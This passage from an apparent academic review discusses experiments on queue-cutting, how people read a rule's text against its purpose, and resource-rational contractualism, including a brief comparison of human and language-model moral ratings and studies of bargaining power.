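Kwon and colleagues conclude that people understand the line's function, which they define as treating everyone's claim to the water as equal. But they test this by asking whether everyone could leave the line without things going badly, so their results can't distinguish people who think about what the line is for from people who universalize.

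### Delays, lost places and what everyone could do

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues used 39 maps to separate universalization from concern about actual outcomes. One group of 49 people judged the character who left the line, and another group of 50 rated what would happen if everyone felt free to leave. The researchers also simulated that scenario by having every character take the shortest available path to the water, with some randomness to prevent deadlocks. The simulation's results correlated at 0.84 with the second group's ratings, so people can apparently imagine the consequences fairly well without being told them.

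For each map, the researchers calculated four measures of what happened when one character left, and a fifth from the simulation.

| Measure | Correlation with moral judgments |
|---|---|
| Total welfare (time saved by the whole group) | 0.73 |
| Places lost by other characters | −0.63 |
| Time lost by other characters | −0.67 |
| Gap between the first and last to finish | 0.17 |
| Total welfare if everyone felt free to leave | 0.65 |

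A model with all five measures correlated with judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.84 for a model without universalization. The improvement is modest, but some of the maps show more clearly why both kinds of thinking matter. In one, a single well lies at the end of a narrow path, and the characters go in two at a time. One character leaves the line and slips in behind the two who have just entered. This slightly raises total welfare and makes the outcome more equal, with little harm to anyone, but the path would jam if everyone did it, and participants thought it was wrong.

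On another map, everyone could leave the line and sort out the collisions fairly easily, but the one character who does leave gets in many others' way. Participants disapproved of this too, so they weren't judging only by what would happen if everyone left the line.

When the researchers analyzed participants individually, universalization helped predict the judgments of 64% of them, a much higher share than estimated in the fishing experiments. Lost places helped predict the judgments of 59%, total welfare 51%, lost time 31% and the gap between first and last 26%.

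The exact weights in the combined model deserve less trust, because the measures overlap and there were only 39 maps. The model gives positive weights to lost time, as if people approved of delaying others, and to a wider gap between first and last. The paper's text describes all five measures as significant, but its table shows that lost time isn't. The result for lost places is easier to believe, because removing that measure made the model worse than removing any other did. People seem to mind when someone overtakes others, separately from the delay it causes.

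The experiment also doesn't show whether people who universalize care about total welfare or about the people who would lose out. The researchers tried a version of universalization that counts only the time lost by characters who end up worse off. It fit almost as well as the version based on total welfare (an AIC of 315.8 versus 314.3, where lower is better).

### Taking turns at being in a hurry

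No character in the water game has a special need, and none has already waited and received a faulty bucket. White and colleagues studied both kinds of exception with stories about children lining up for a snack in a classroom.

Their account of need comes from a model of lines by Gad Allon and Eran Hanany. Someone who will never see the others again has no selfish reason to let anyone ahead. But people who often stand in line might all gain from letting urgent cases go first, because each of them will sometimes be the urgent case. This arrangement can last among self-interested people if

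δ / (1 − δ) ≥ [c_L / (c_H − c_L)] × [1 / (α(1 − α))].

δ is how much people value the next line compared with the current one, c_H is the cost of waiting for someone in an urgent situation, c_L is the cost for everyone else, and α is the share of people whose situation is urgent. The condition is easiest to meet when people are patient, when waiting is much worse for the urgent cases, and when about half of the people are urgent cases. If there are too many, everyone else constantly has to give way. If there are too few, people in line can't expect to need the favor themselves.

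The researchers combined this with the line's function, which they summarize as "if you pay the cost of waiting in line, you should get the reward". Their full model of the probability that someone will accept cutting is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−[w₁E + w₂s + w₃s(r − c)])).

E is the left side of the previous condition minus the right side, so it is positive when the arrangement can last. The variable s is 1 if the child would get a snack by cutting and 0 if not, as when the child only wants a napkin. The variable r is how much of the reward the child has already received, and c is how much of the waiting the child has done. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are estimated from the data.

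In one story, a boy waits his full turn and gets a bag of cookies, but half of them are crushed. For him, r is 0.5 and c is 1, so r − c is −0.5. He got less than he waited for, and under the model that can justify an exception for him.

Suppose a very hungry girl has just arrived and also wants to go to the front. Participants rated the cost of waiting and the frequency of each situation from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted frequency into α. Suppose the boy's situation were rated 3 for cost and 2 for frequency, and the girl's 5 and 4, with a cost of 1 to the others in both cases. If people value the next line 80% as much as this one, the left side of the condition is 4, and the right side is about 4.8 for the boy and 1 for the girl. The arrangement can therefore last for very hungry children but not for children with crushed cookies, whereas judging by the function of the line favors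 the boy.

| Method of judging | Boy with crushed cookies | Very hungry girl who just arrived |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait your turn" | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Delay to the others | One more child to serve | One more child to serve |
| Benefit to the child | Smaller | Larger |
| Universalization | Acceptable, because few bags have crushed cookies | Depends on how many children would say they were very hungry |
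| Taking turns in a repeated game | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| Function of the line | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

White and colleagues needed both turn-taking and the rule's function to explain people's judgments. They compared models using the BIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. In their first study, with 48 participants after exclusions, the model with function alone scored −12.5, the one with turn-taking alone (the repeated game) scored 0.9, and the one with both scored −21.2. Participants were much less willing to let a child cut in line for a snack than for something else.

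The second study, with 200 participants after exclusions, added stories like the one about the crushed cookies. Accounting for r − c improved the score from −1.4 to −16.0, so people seem to care about how much of the wait a child has completed and how much of the reward the child has received. The best model in each study correlated above 0.9 with average judgments, although the researchers measured this on the data they used to fit the model.

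The function term leaves out fault, which people probably care about. In another story, a girl waits through half the line, then leaves to play with some toys. If that counts as half of a full wait, her r − c is −0.5, the same as for the boy with the crushed cookies, even though she chose to leave and he did nothing wrong. White and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't include fault. They also found large differences between participants, which averages conceal.

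The repeated game is also weaker evidence for contractualism than it might seem. White and colleagues treat a lasting arrangement as a sign that everyone would agree to it. But never letting anyone cut is also a lasting arrangement, and the condition doesn't determine which one people would choose. Participants might also give similar answers just because they had more sympathy for children with greater needs.

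### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Participants in the queue studies judged whether cutting is acceptable, while legal philosophers have long argued about whether someone who respects a rule's purpose has broken the rule at all. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. He thought there might be doubt about roller skates, but that the rule's words plainly forbid an ordinary car, and that nobody needs to consider its purpose to see this. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that some residents want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it endangers nobody. Fuller took this to show that people always need to know a rule's purpose to know what it covers.

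Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, tested how ordinary people decide such cases. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around, jumped and barked. The stated purpose of the ban was to avoid bothering the customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight possible violations. Nearly everyone (97%) said a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and only 7% said a goldfish did. They split almost evenly over a guide dog, and 48% said it broke the rule.

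Volunteers also rated on seven-point scales whether each animal or object was a dog and whether it bothered the customers. Each additional point on the dog scale doubled the odds that they would see a violation, while each additional point on the bother scale raised the odds by about half. The researchers then varied a rule's text and purpose separately in experiments with more rules. The text again mattered more than the purpose overall.

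Moral purposes had more influence when conditions encouraged a spontaneous answer, while people kept more closely to the rule's text when conditions encouraged analysis. This fits poorly with Awad and colleagues' proposal that people apply rules quickly and use slower thinking to find exceptions. One possible reason for the finding is that spontaneous answers depended more on whether the person being judged deserved blame. People may judge blame quickly even when working out a rule's purpose takes longer.

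The difference between breaking a rule and acting wrongly also explains how people can care so much about a rule's text in these studies and still make exceptions for line-cutters. Someone can think that a guide dog violates the restaurant's ban and that its owner should bring it in anyway. Similarly, hardly anyone minds when a customer skips the line to replace the wrong coffee.

People disagree even about what counts as breaking a rule. Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023), in *Rule is a dual character concept*, report that when someone violates a rule's text without being to blame, about half of participants say the person broke the rule. A dual character concept is one that people can apply in two ways, either by concrete features or by underlying values. For example, someone might say that a person who paints by numbers is an artist in one sense but not in another.

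*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) extended this research to 15 countries. People generally relied more on the letter of a rule than on its spirit, though the size of the difference varied considerably between countries. Legal experts kept closer to the text than laypeople did. In another experiment, pairs of participants had an incentive to interpret rules the same way but couldn't communicate. This made them more literal, since both could read the text but they might have disagreed about its purpose.

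Coordination gives people a reason to respect a line even when an exception would do no harm. Strangers can see who arrived first but not who has a plane to catch. This may be why more than a quarter of participants objected to leaving the useless line in the water game. White and colleagues also cite a study of fans queuing for the band U2, in which people punished those who went out of order even when it made no difference to the outcome. Coordination might also help explain the coffee-shop cases, because a customer can show that he got the wrong drink but can't easily prove that he is in a hurry. To test this, researchers could describe a hurried customer who shows everyone a boarding pass for a flight about to leave. The boarding pass should make people much more lenient if they reject hurried customers mainly because anyone could lie, but it should make less difference if they object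 because he hasn't waited his turn.

### Is a theory of purposes enough?

People can infer a rule's purpose even if nobody agreed to the rule. The restaurant owner banned dogs without negotiating with anybody, and people could still work out that a goldfish was fine. If a king had made the rule about the two wells, the traveler could ask what the king wanted instead of what the villagers agreed to. So people could be judging an exception acceptable when it doesn't interfere with the rule's purpose, without thinking about bargaining. This theory would explain the spoon, the wrong coffee and the crushed cookies.

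Such a theory has to explain how people identify a rule's purpose. *Purposes in Law and in Life* (Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, 2022) connects the debate about this in legal philosophy with psychological research on how people attribute purposes in general. A rule's makers may have intended one purpose, its current followers may use it for another, and a third may justify keeping it.

The queue researchers describe the purpose of a line in different ways. Levine and colleagues say it is to distribute burdens and benefits fairly and predictably, Kwon and colleagues say it is to treat everyone's claim as equal, and White and colleagues say it is to match rewards to waiting. These descriptions can lead to different verdicts. The girl who left for the toys has already done some of the waiting, which counts in her favor if the purpose is to match rewards to waiting. If the purpose is to treat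 everyone's claim as equal, it is less clear that her earlier wait gives her a better claim than a child who is in line now.

According to RRC, people attribute to a rule the purpose that would explain why everyone agreed to it. Kwon and colleagues make the same suggestion about lines, but leave it for later research. Without independent evidence of what people think a line is for, a researcher could choose whichever purpose fits the exceptions that people accept. It would be better to have one group watch ordinary lines and say what the lines are for, then use those answers to predict which exceptions a second group will accept.

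Emergencies are hard to explain by the line's purpose alone. The deli customer with diabetes wants the main service and hasn't waited, so letting her go first conflicts with every version of that purpose. Yet people judged hers the most acceptable reason for cutting in the deli. Those in line would presumably agree to let her go first, since they would want the same treatment, but concern for her welfare explains the judgment just as well. The case therefore shows that people consider something besides the line's purpose, but not that they consider what everyone would agree to.

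Consent is better evidence for contractualism. If everyone in the coffee shop tells the hurried customer to go ahead, he may do so, even though he still gets his coffee without waiting. Their agreement makes this acceptable, and the purpose of the line doesn't explain why. Someone who judges exceptions by a rule's purpose could reply that the line exists to protect the people in it, who can give up that protection. This reply is reasonable, but it brings the theory much closer to contractualism, because the purpose now depends on what the people in line would accept.

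The two theories' predictions differ most clearly when a rule has a purpose that the people subject to it would reject. Suppose a nightclub makes people line up outside only so that it looks popular. Someone who cuts the line doesn't interfere with this purpose, because the line is as long as before. Cutting would be acceptable under a theory based on the owner's purpose, but the people waiting would not agree to it. If participants who know why the line exists still object, they are judging by something other than the owner's purpose. None of the queue experiments has included a case like this.

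## When to follow the rule and when to think further

Someone who sees a customer walk to the front of a coffee shop line could apply the rule against cutting in line, think about what the line is for, imagine everyone doing the same, or imagine asking the people who are waiting. These methods sometimes give different answers. A theory that includes all of them has to predict which one people will use. Otherwise, its proponents could explain any verdict afterwards by picking a method that leads to it. Levine and colleagues call this the mechanism-selection problem.

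According to resource-rational contractualism, people think harder when a better answer is worth the extra effort. Levine and colleagues expect this when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when someone expects to gain personally from reconsidering the rule.

Past agreements probably don't fit unusual cases. Early in the COVID pandemic, people adopted broad new rules, such as isolating completely and wearing a mask at all times. Later they accepted exceptions, such as meeting a small "pod" of close contacts or lowering a mask on a plane to sip water. Levine and colleagues interpret the broad rules as a rough first attempt at a new agreement after the world had changed, and the exceptions as refinements. They add that unusual cases can also make imagined bargaining unreliable, because it is hard to guess what other people want. In 2020, a host might not have known whether a guest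 would mind eating indoors, and would have done better to ask.

A wrong answer does more harm when the stakes are high. This should matter most when the case is also unusual, because a rule's average loss (pL in the earlier formula) depends on both how often the rule goes wrong and how much is at stake. A pilot landing a full plane has a lot at stake, but the checklist was made for this situation, so it rarely goes wrong and there is little to gain from reconsidering it. In their instructions for language models, Levine and colleagues asked for an imagined negotiation only if a case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

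The prediction about personal gain differs from the others. Suppose two colleagues want the same vacant office, which by custom goes to whoever has worked there longer. The newer colleague has a job offer from another firm and expects to do well in a negotiation, so he has a reason to question the custom. He might make the effort to do so even if the outcome would be no better for the two of them together. Many theories of moral judgment would predict this, since people often look harder for flaws in rules that disadvantage them.

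### A formula for choosing a method

In their paper on AI alignment, Levine and colleagues offer one way to make the tradeoff precise. The agent chooses the method m with the highest value of

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)].

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, and Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with not cooperating. Multiplying the gains gives the quantity the Nash bargaining solution maximizes. The formula takes the expected value, E, because the agent is unsure how much other people care about the outcome. C is the effort of using the method, which includes computation, remembering a complicated rule, and getting information from other people.

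Suppose following a rule would yield an expected product of 6 and take 0.5 units of effort, while imagining a negotiation would yield 8 and take 3. Subtracting effort from product gives 5.5 for the rule and 5 for the negotiation, so following the rule is better. If more is at stake, so that both products are five times larger but the effort is unchanged, imagining the negotiation is better, 37 to 29.5. It takes 2.5 more units of effort than following the rule in both cases, but it improves the product by only 2 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

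These numbers are invented. Levine and colleagues leave for future work the task of measuring how much time and effort each method takes and how accurate it is, so the formula can't yet predict the stakes at which someone will switch methods.

### Problems with the formula

The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility, as the token example with Ana and Ben showed. But the units matter once we subtract a cost from the product. Suppose we measure Ben's utility in units one-fifth the size. His gains become five times larger as numbers, and so do both products, so bargaining now comes out ahead, 37 to 29.5. This is the same switch as before, although nobody has more at stake.

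The problem gets worse in larger groups. If ten people each gain 2 units, the product is 1,024, and a cost of 3 hardly matters. If the same gains and cost are measured in units twice as large, each person gains 1, the product is 1, and the cost is 1.5, so the method is no longer worth using.

The formula also fails when both people lose, because two losses multiply to a positive number. An arrangement that leaves two people worse off by 3 and 4 has a product of 12, while one that leaves them better off by 2 and 4 has a product of only 8. Bargaining theorists avoid this by considering only agreements that leave nobody worse off than they would be with no deal. The formula needs a similar restriction, because a method can lead to an arrangement that hurts people, as when Hank misjudges what his neighbor would accept.

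Adding the logarithms of the gains instead of multiplying the gains solves the problem with units. Changing Ben's units then adds the same amount to every method's score, so the differences between the scores stay the same.

| How the gains are scored | Rule | Bargaining | Advantage of bargaining before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Product, with Ben's gains five times larger | 30 | 40 | 10 |
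| Sum of logarithms | 1.79 | 2.08 | 0.29 |
| Sum of logarithms, with Ben's gains five times larger | 3.40 | 3.69 | 0.29 |

But this also removes the effect of the stakes. Ben's gains might be five times larger because we changed the units or because he really has five times as much to gain, and taking logarithms has the same effect in both cases. If following the rule is the better choice when little is at stake, it is still the better choice when every gain is a thousand times larger.

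Logarithms also require every gain to be positive. If Hank follows the rule and turns the stranger away, he and his neighbor gain nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any deal that benefits both of them even slightly would then score higher than following the rule, however much effort it took to find.

A better solution is to subtract the cost of thinking from the gain of whoever does the thinking, and then multiply everyone's gains together. Suppose Ana does the thinking. Under the rule she gains 3 and Ben gains 2, and bargaining would raise her gain to 4 and leave his at 2. If following the rule costs her 0.1 and bargaining costs her 1.2, the rule scores 5.8 and bargaining scores 5.6. If everyone's gains are five times larger and the costs stay the same, bargaining scores 188 and the rule scores 149. Changing the units of Ben's gains, or of Ana's gains and costs together,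 multiplies both scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect which method scores higher. This version still has to exclude arrangements that leave someone worse off.

No version of the formula captures the prediction about personal gain, because the product doesn't favor anyone in particular. An agent who followed the formula would keep the seniority custom unless a new arrangement was better for the two colleagues jointly.

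### Testing the effect of stakes

In *Resource-rational moral judgment* (2024), Wu, Ren and colleagues tested whether people rely less on rules as the stakes rise. They recruited 220 people online and kept the 200 who passed comprehension questions. Each person read one of two dilemmas, with either low or high stakes, for a total of 50 people in each of the four conditions.

In the first dilemma, an urgent care doctor has a line of ten patients. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, their severity, and how long the patient had waited. Symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. The first patient in line was never the sickest, and the difference in severity between the first patient and the sickest was the same in both versions. The rule "first come, first served" favored the first patient, but someone weighing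 the consequences might choose another.

The second dilemma was a variation on the blue-house case. A stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten of his neighbors' front doors blue. Both amounts are well above what people typically ask for having a door painted, so the neighbors would presumably agree in either case if Hank shared the money.

Participants rated how acceptable it was to follow the rule and how acceptable it was to break it, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). The researchers also gave the questions to three language models, 50 times each. The table shows the average ratings as the stakes went from low to high.

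| Action | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient first | 5.6 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 2.1 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 → 5.4 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 6.5 → 6.3 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| Accept the stranger's offer | 4.4 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 3.8 | 4.9 → 5.3 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

All four human ratings changed in the direction RRC predicts, though the drop in the rating for turning the stranger away was small and only just significant (p = 0.04). Even with $5 million on offer, people found refusing more acceptable than accepting. Asked to say in their own words whom the doctor should treat first, more participants chose a sicker patient over the first in line when the stakes were high.

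These results fit RRC, but they don't show that anyone switched methods. Someone who imagines a negotiation in both versions should also be more comfortable with $5 million, because it makes the neighbors' agreement more certain. The bargaining model for the original blue-house experiments already predicted that acceptance would rise with the offer, even if no one switched methods. Someone who always weighs consequences might care more about the gap between a medium and a severe illness than about the gap between a mild and a medium one, even if the gaps are equal on a severity scale.

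Participants may also have switched from one rule to another. "Treat the sickest first" is a familiar rule for emergencies that takes little thought to apply. To test this, researchers could describe a very sick patient who needs hours of treatment and a slightly less sick one whom the doctor could save in two minutes. People who weigh the consequences would often choose the second patient, while people who apply the emergency rule would choose the first.

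Wu and colleagues also mention threshold deontology, the view that people should follow moral rules until the consequences of doing so become bad enough. It predicts much the same pattern in the doctor's case without involving saved effort. The researchers object that it leaves out agreement, which is a fair criticism of its scope but doesn't help to explain the doctor's case.

The payments to the neighbors are more informative. Participants said how much Hank should give each neighbor if he accepted. When the offer was $5 million, many answers clustered around giving away half the money. When it was $50,000, the answers were more spread out, and more of them were small amounts that would probably just cover the damage. Someone who worked out the Nash solution would recommend giving away at least half in both cases, so this difference is some evidence that people thought about the two cases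 differently.

Wu and colleagues regard the even split as distinctive of contractualist thinking, but half is the right answer only if Hank makes a separate deal for each door or the neighbors bargain as a single party. If the stranger wants all ten doors or none, the deal has eleven parties, and any of them can block it. The Nash solution gives each party the same gain, which leaves Hank with about one-eleventh of the money. Participants may have had one of the first two arrangements in mind, or they may have applied the simple rule of splitting the money evenly.

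The language models were inconsistent. GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction as people's, except that it always gave the highest possible rating to turning the stranger away. But when asked whom the doctor should treat, it always chose the first patient, at both levels of stakes. GPT-3.5 often failed the comprehension questions or declined to give a rating, and the stakes had no significant effect on the ratings it gave. Mixtral favored treating someone other than the first patient regardless of the stakes. It rated the stranger's offer much more acceptable at $5 million, but almost always gave the neighbors nothing.

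All three models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The statistical tests also require careful interpretation, because 50 answers from one model to the same question are not like answers from 50 people. GPT-4's half-point increase for accepting the stranger's offer was highly significant mainly because its answers varied little.

The human participants had no stake in either dilemma. They earned the same amount however hard they thought, and Hank's $5 million gave them no reason to think harder. The experiment tests RRC only if people approach imaginary cases with the habits they use in real ones. That is plausible, but it means the results are about how much effort a case seems to deserve, not how people weigh what they themselves stand to gain or lose.

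The researchers didn't measure effort either. They suggest limiting people's time or prompting them to think longer, and predict that people with more time would rely less on the rule. Some earlier studies of time pressure and distraction found that pressure made people judge less by consequences, but others found no effect or the opposite. Another approach is to make the more demanding method even harder to use. In an earlier version of the study, Wu, Ren and Levine also varied the number of patients in line, reasoning that people would fall back on simpler methods when there was more to compare. This test is useful because someone who cares only about the stakes has no reason to return to the rule when the line gets longer.

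### Who switches and who doesn't

Average acceptance can rise with the stakes even if nobody switches methods. Suppose people who apply the property rule accept the stranger's offer 10% of the time whatever the stakes, while people who imagine a negotiation accept it 60% of the time at low stakes and 90% at high stakes. In a group split evenly between the two, acceptance would rise from 35% to 50%. Researchers therefore need to look at individuals to tell whether people switch methods.

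| Type of person | Accepts at low stakes | Accepts at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies the rule | 10% | 10% |
| Always imagines a negotiation | 60% | 90% |
| Switches from the rule to negotiation | 10% | 90% |

In *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (2025), Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues gave participants a case that people could judge either by a standard rule or by virtual bargaining, and fitted a probabilistic model of which method each person used. About a third of participants switched as RRC predicts, applying the rule when the stakes were low and bargaining when they were high. Another third consistently followed the rule, and the remaining third consistently bargained. A model in which people bargain when the stakes are low and follow the rule when they are high did not fit the data.

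This is better evidence for switching than the averages in the doctor and front-door dilemmas. It also shows that switching was limited, since about two-thirds of participants used the same method throughout. The failure of the reversed model is weaker evidence, because hardly anyone would expect people to think harder about trivial matters. A stronger test would be a comparison with a model in which everyone uses one method, but some people need a much better deal than others before they accept. Someone who needs a better deal could refuse every low offer and accept every high one, and so look like someone who switches.

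The people who didn't switch could still be resource-rational if their switching points lay outside the range of stakes they saw. The original blue-house experiments provide some support for this, since people accepted damage far more readily to save Hank's son than to earn money. But a defender of RRC could explain any pattern by giving each person a suitable switching point. To prevent this, researchers could use an unrelated task to estimate how effortful each person finds careful thinking, and then predict who will switch first.

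### The cost of choosing a method

Deciding how hard to think also takes effort. To apply the formula exactly, an agent would have to know that bargaining would produce 8 and the rule only 6. The obvious way to find out is to do the bargaining, which uses the effort that following the rule would have saved. If the agent instead used a quicker way to choose between methods, it would need a way to choose that one too.

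Defenders of resource rationality accept that choosing the best method perfectly would be even harder than making the original decision perfectly. They argue that people instead rely on simple habits, which they may have inherited, learned from experience or copied from others, and which only have to work well on average. For example, a person might think further whenever a case feels strange or a lot of money is involved. Such a habit takes almost no effort, although it sometimes leads people to agonize over minor decisions or rush major ones.

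Even a simple habit of choosing between the rule and bargaining may not be worth having. In the earlier example, the rule scores 5.5 and bargaining 5 in ordinary cases, while in high-stakes cases the rule scores 29.5 and bargaining 37. If one case in ten is high-stakes, always following the rule averages 7.9 and always bargaining averages 8.2. Choosing correctly every time averages 8.65, so it is worthwhile only if the effort of choosing lowers the score by less than 0.45 per case. If only one case in twenty is high-stakes, always following the rule averages 6.7, slightly better than 6.6 for always bargaining. People who never switch may therefore be behaving sensibly, and small differences in the cases they usually meet could determine which method they settle on.

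This answer to the objection is reasonable, but it makes RRC harder to test. If people's habits only have to work on average, an isolated mistake can't count against the theory. Researchers would need to know what mix of cases people normally encounter, and nobody has measured this for moral decisions.

### Rules in matters of life and death

In a commentary published in June 2026, Conway, Lam and Sedikides agree with much of RRC but question its prediction about stakes. They point to research on life-and-death dilemmas, in which people often follow a rule, such as the rule against killing, instead of calculating how to save the most lives. If higher stakes led people to think harder and set rules aside, rules should matter least in these dilemmas.

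Their explanation is that moral judgments affect a person's reputation. Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for the sake of several others seems warm and trustworthy, and people prefer partners like that. People know how their judgments look to others and adjust them to the audience. Observers also find a person who seems to refuse out of rigid obedience to a rule more self-righteous than one who seems to refuse out of concern for the victim.

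The research shows that high stakes don't always make people more willing to break rules. This is weaker evidence against RRC than it first appears, because thinking harder about an agreement need not lead to the same answer as adding up lives. If a bystander imagines asking the person who would die, that person will probably refuse, since no payment could make the deal worthwhile. The verdict then matches the rule against killing even though the bystander thought carefully. The verdict could differ if the bystander imagines everyone agreeing on a policy before they know who will be in danger, because each person would have a better chance of surviving under a policy of saving the larger number. RRC doesn't specify which of these negotiations people imagine.

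The dilemmas where higher stakes did make people more flexible differ in this respect. A neighbor can repaint his door, and $5 million more than makes up for the trouble. The patient at the front of the doctor's line only has to wait longer. Researchers could test whether this explains the difference by holding the number of lives saved constant while varying what the victim loses, from a damaged car to a broken arm to death. If people are thinking about what the victim would agree to, they should become much less willing to break the rule once the victim would no longer consent. If they mainly want to seem trustworthy, their answers should depend more on whether anyone will learn of them.

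In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues treat both reputation and the choice of strategy as areas where the theory could be extended, not as challenges to it. Reputation would be easy to add to the formula as another benefit or cost. But a good reputation benefits the person making the judgment, and what makes that person look good isn't always what the affected parties would agree to.

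### Preferences and persistent habits

In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Peter Kardos objects more broadly that the methods of moral judgment may be less hierarchical than RRC suggests, and that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which one people use. He cites incongruent decisions, people's preferences among kinds of judgment, and the continuing influence of model-free decisions, which rely on stored results.

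Under RRC, whether people follow the rule or think further depends on the stakes, the strangeness of the case and personal gain, as well as capacity. Kardos has a stronger point about habits that persist. In the 2018 blue-house study, many people who would have been satisfied in the neighbor's place still doubted that Hank could ethically accept. They had already done the harder thinking, so the rule no longer saved them effort, but it still seems to have influenced their answers.

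The formula can't easily explain this, because the agent in it picks one method and acts on the result. People may instead weigh the answers from several methods. Higher stakes might then increase the weight on imagined agreement while leaving some weight on the rule. This would explain why participants could find it quite acceptable both to turn the stranger away and to accept his offer. When the methods disagree, each person should give an in-between rating if people mix methods within a judgment, but a clear yes or no if they switch between methods.

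### Situations that call for a rule

Another of the 2026 commentaries, "The veil and the deal", proposes that people first decide whether a rule governs a situation. If they think one does, they try to find out what it is, or work out what a plausible rule would be, rather than asking what the people involved would prefer.

The commentary suggests two cues that might lead people to see a situation this way. The first is a need to coordinate, as in road traffic, where misjudging what others will do can be disastrous. The second is a public setting. Family and friends usually know one another's preferences and expect others to judge them by how much care they show. Strangers in a library know much less about each other's preferences, and guessing at them may even seem intrusive, so they look for a rule about talking.

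When people need to coordinate, higher stakes favor following the rule over thinking further, which reverses the usual prediction. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow mountain road where, by custom, the car going downhill backs up. The downhill driver is late for surgery and correctly believes that the other driver would let her through if she could explain. But the other driver can't hear her, expects her to back up, and keeps going. The more dangerous a collision would be, the more reason she has to follow the custom.

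RRC can accommodate this case, because an agreement that only one person has imagined is worth little if it depends on the other person's cooperation. In the formula, bargaining would lead to a worse arrangement than the rule, and raising the stakes would increase the rule's advantage. The general prediction therefore needs a qualification, since higher stakes should favor more thinking when the main risk is that the rule gives a bad answer, but favor the rule when the main risk is that people will act on different answers.

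The commentary lists medical triage among the areas where people expect a rule. If people do expect a rule there, participants who abandoned "first come, first served" in the doctor's dilemma may have been looking for the rule that applies to serious illness rather than weighing the consequences for each patient. The test with the slightly less sick patient who needs only two minutes would also help distinguish these two explanations.

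The commentary suggests testing the cue about coordination with a traffic simulation that varies the penalty for getting in each other's way, to see whether people start looking for or inventing rules as the penalty rises. For public settings, researchers could vary audience size, how well people know each other, or how formal the room looks.

The commentary also points out that RRC doesn't distinguish between people who believe a rule already exists and people who are only guessing what one might be. Those who believe a rule exists probably work harder to learn it and are slower to excuse themselves for breaking it. A visitor to an unfamiliar park might spend ten minutes looking for a sign about dogs, though she could guess in a few seconds whether anyone there would mind hers. For her, following the rule takes more effort than imagining what people would agree to.

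## Is what people would agree to the right standard?

What people would agree to depends partly on who can do without an agreement, and some of those affected by a decision can't agree to anything. Critics therefore question whether people aim at agreement when they make moral judgments, and whether they should.

### Who has to climb down the well

Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch down the same well. To get both back, one of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. If they can't agree, Frank loses much more than Sam, so Sam has more bargaining power.

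Suppose the ring is worth 10 units to Frank, the watch is worth 2 to Sam, and whoever climbs down loses 1. If Frank climbs, he gains 9 and Sam gains 2, for a product of 18. If Sam climbs, Frank gains 10 and Sam gains 1, for a product of 10. The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the larger product, so Frank should climb. Someone who adds up welfare has no preference, because the total is 11 either way.

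In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (2024), Le Pargneux and Cushman recruited 3,025 people in the United States for five preregistered experiments that used stories like this. In another story, two colleagues of equal rank can close a deal only if one of them rushes to the airport for a signature, and only one of them will get a $100,000 bonus. Participants rated how appropriate it was for one character to ask the other to do the unpleasant job, or to refuse to do it himself. The story stayed the same except for which character asked or refused.

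The table gives average ratings from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate). In experiments 4 and 5, the scores are averages of five moral ratings, including ratings of blame and character. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment | Participants after exclusions | What the character does | Stronger party | Weaker party | Cohen's d |
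|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | Asks | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 366 | Refuses | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 364 | Refuses | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| 5a | 460 | Asks | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
| 5b | 472 | Refuses | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

People gave the stronger party more leeway in every experiment, but they didn't exactly approve of him. They rated his refusal close to the neutral point of 50 in experiments 2 and 4, and clearly below it in experiment 5b.

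In experiment 3, with 754 participants, the weaker party always refused, and the researchers varied how much he had at stake. This made almost no difference to how harshly people judged him (d = 0.06), although the researchers had expected harsher judgments the more he stood to lose. For example, the colleague with the bonus scored 25.4 when the bonus was $1,000 and 21.3 when it was $100,000.

This result fits bargaining theory better than the researchers' prediction did. If the two items are worth F to Frank and S to Sam, and climbing costs c, the product when Frank climbs exceeds the product when Sam climbs by

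(F − c) × S − F × (S − c) = c × (F − S).

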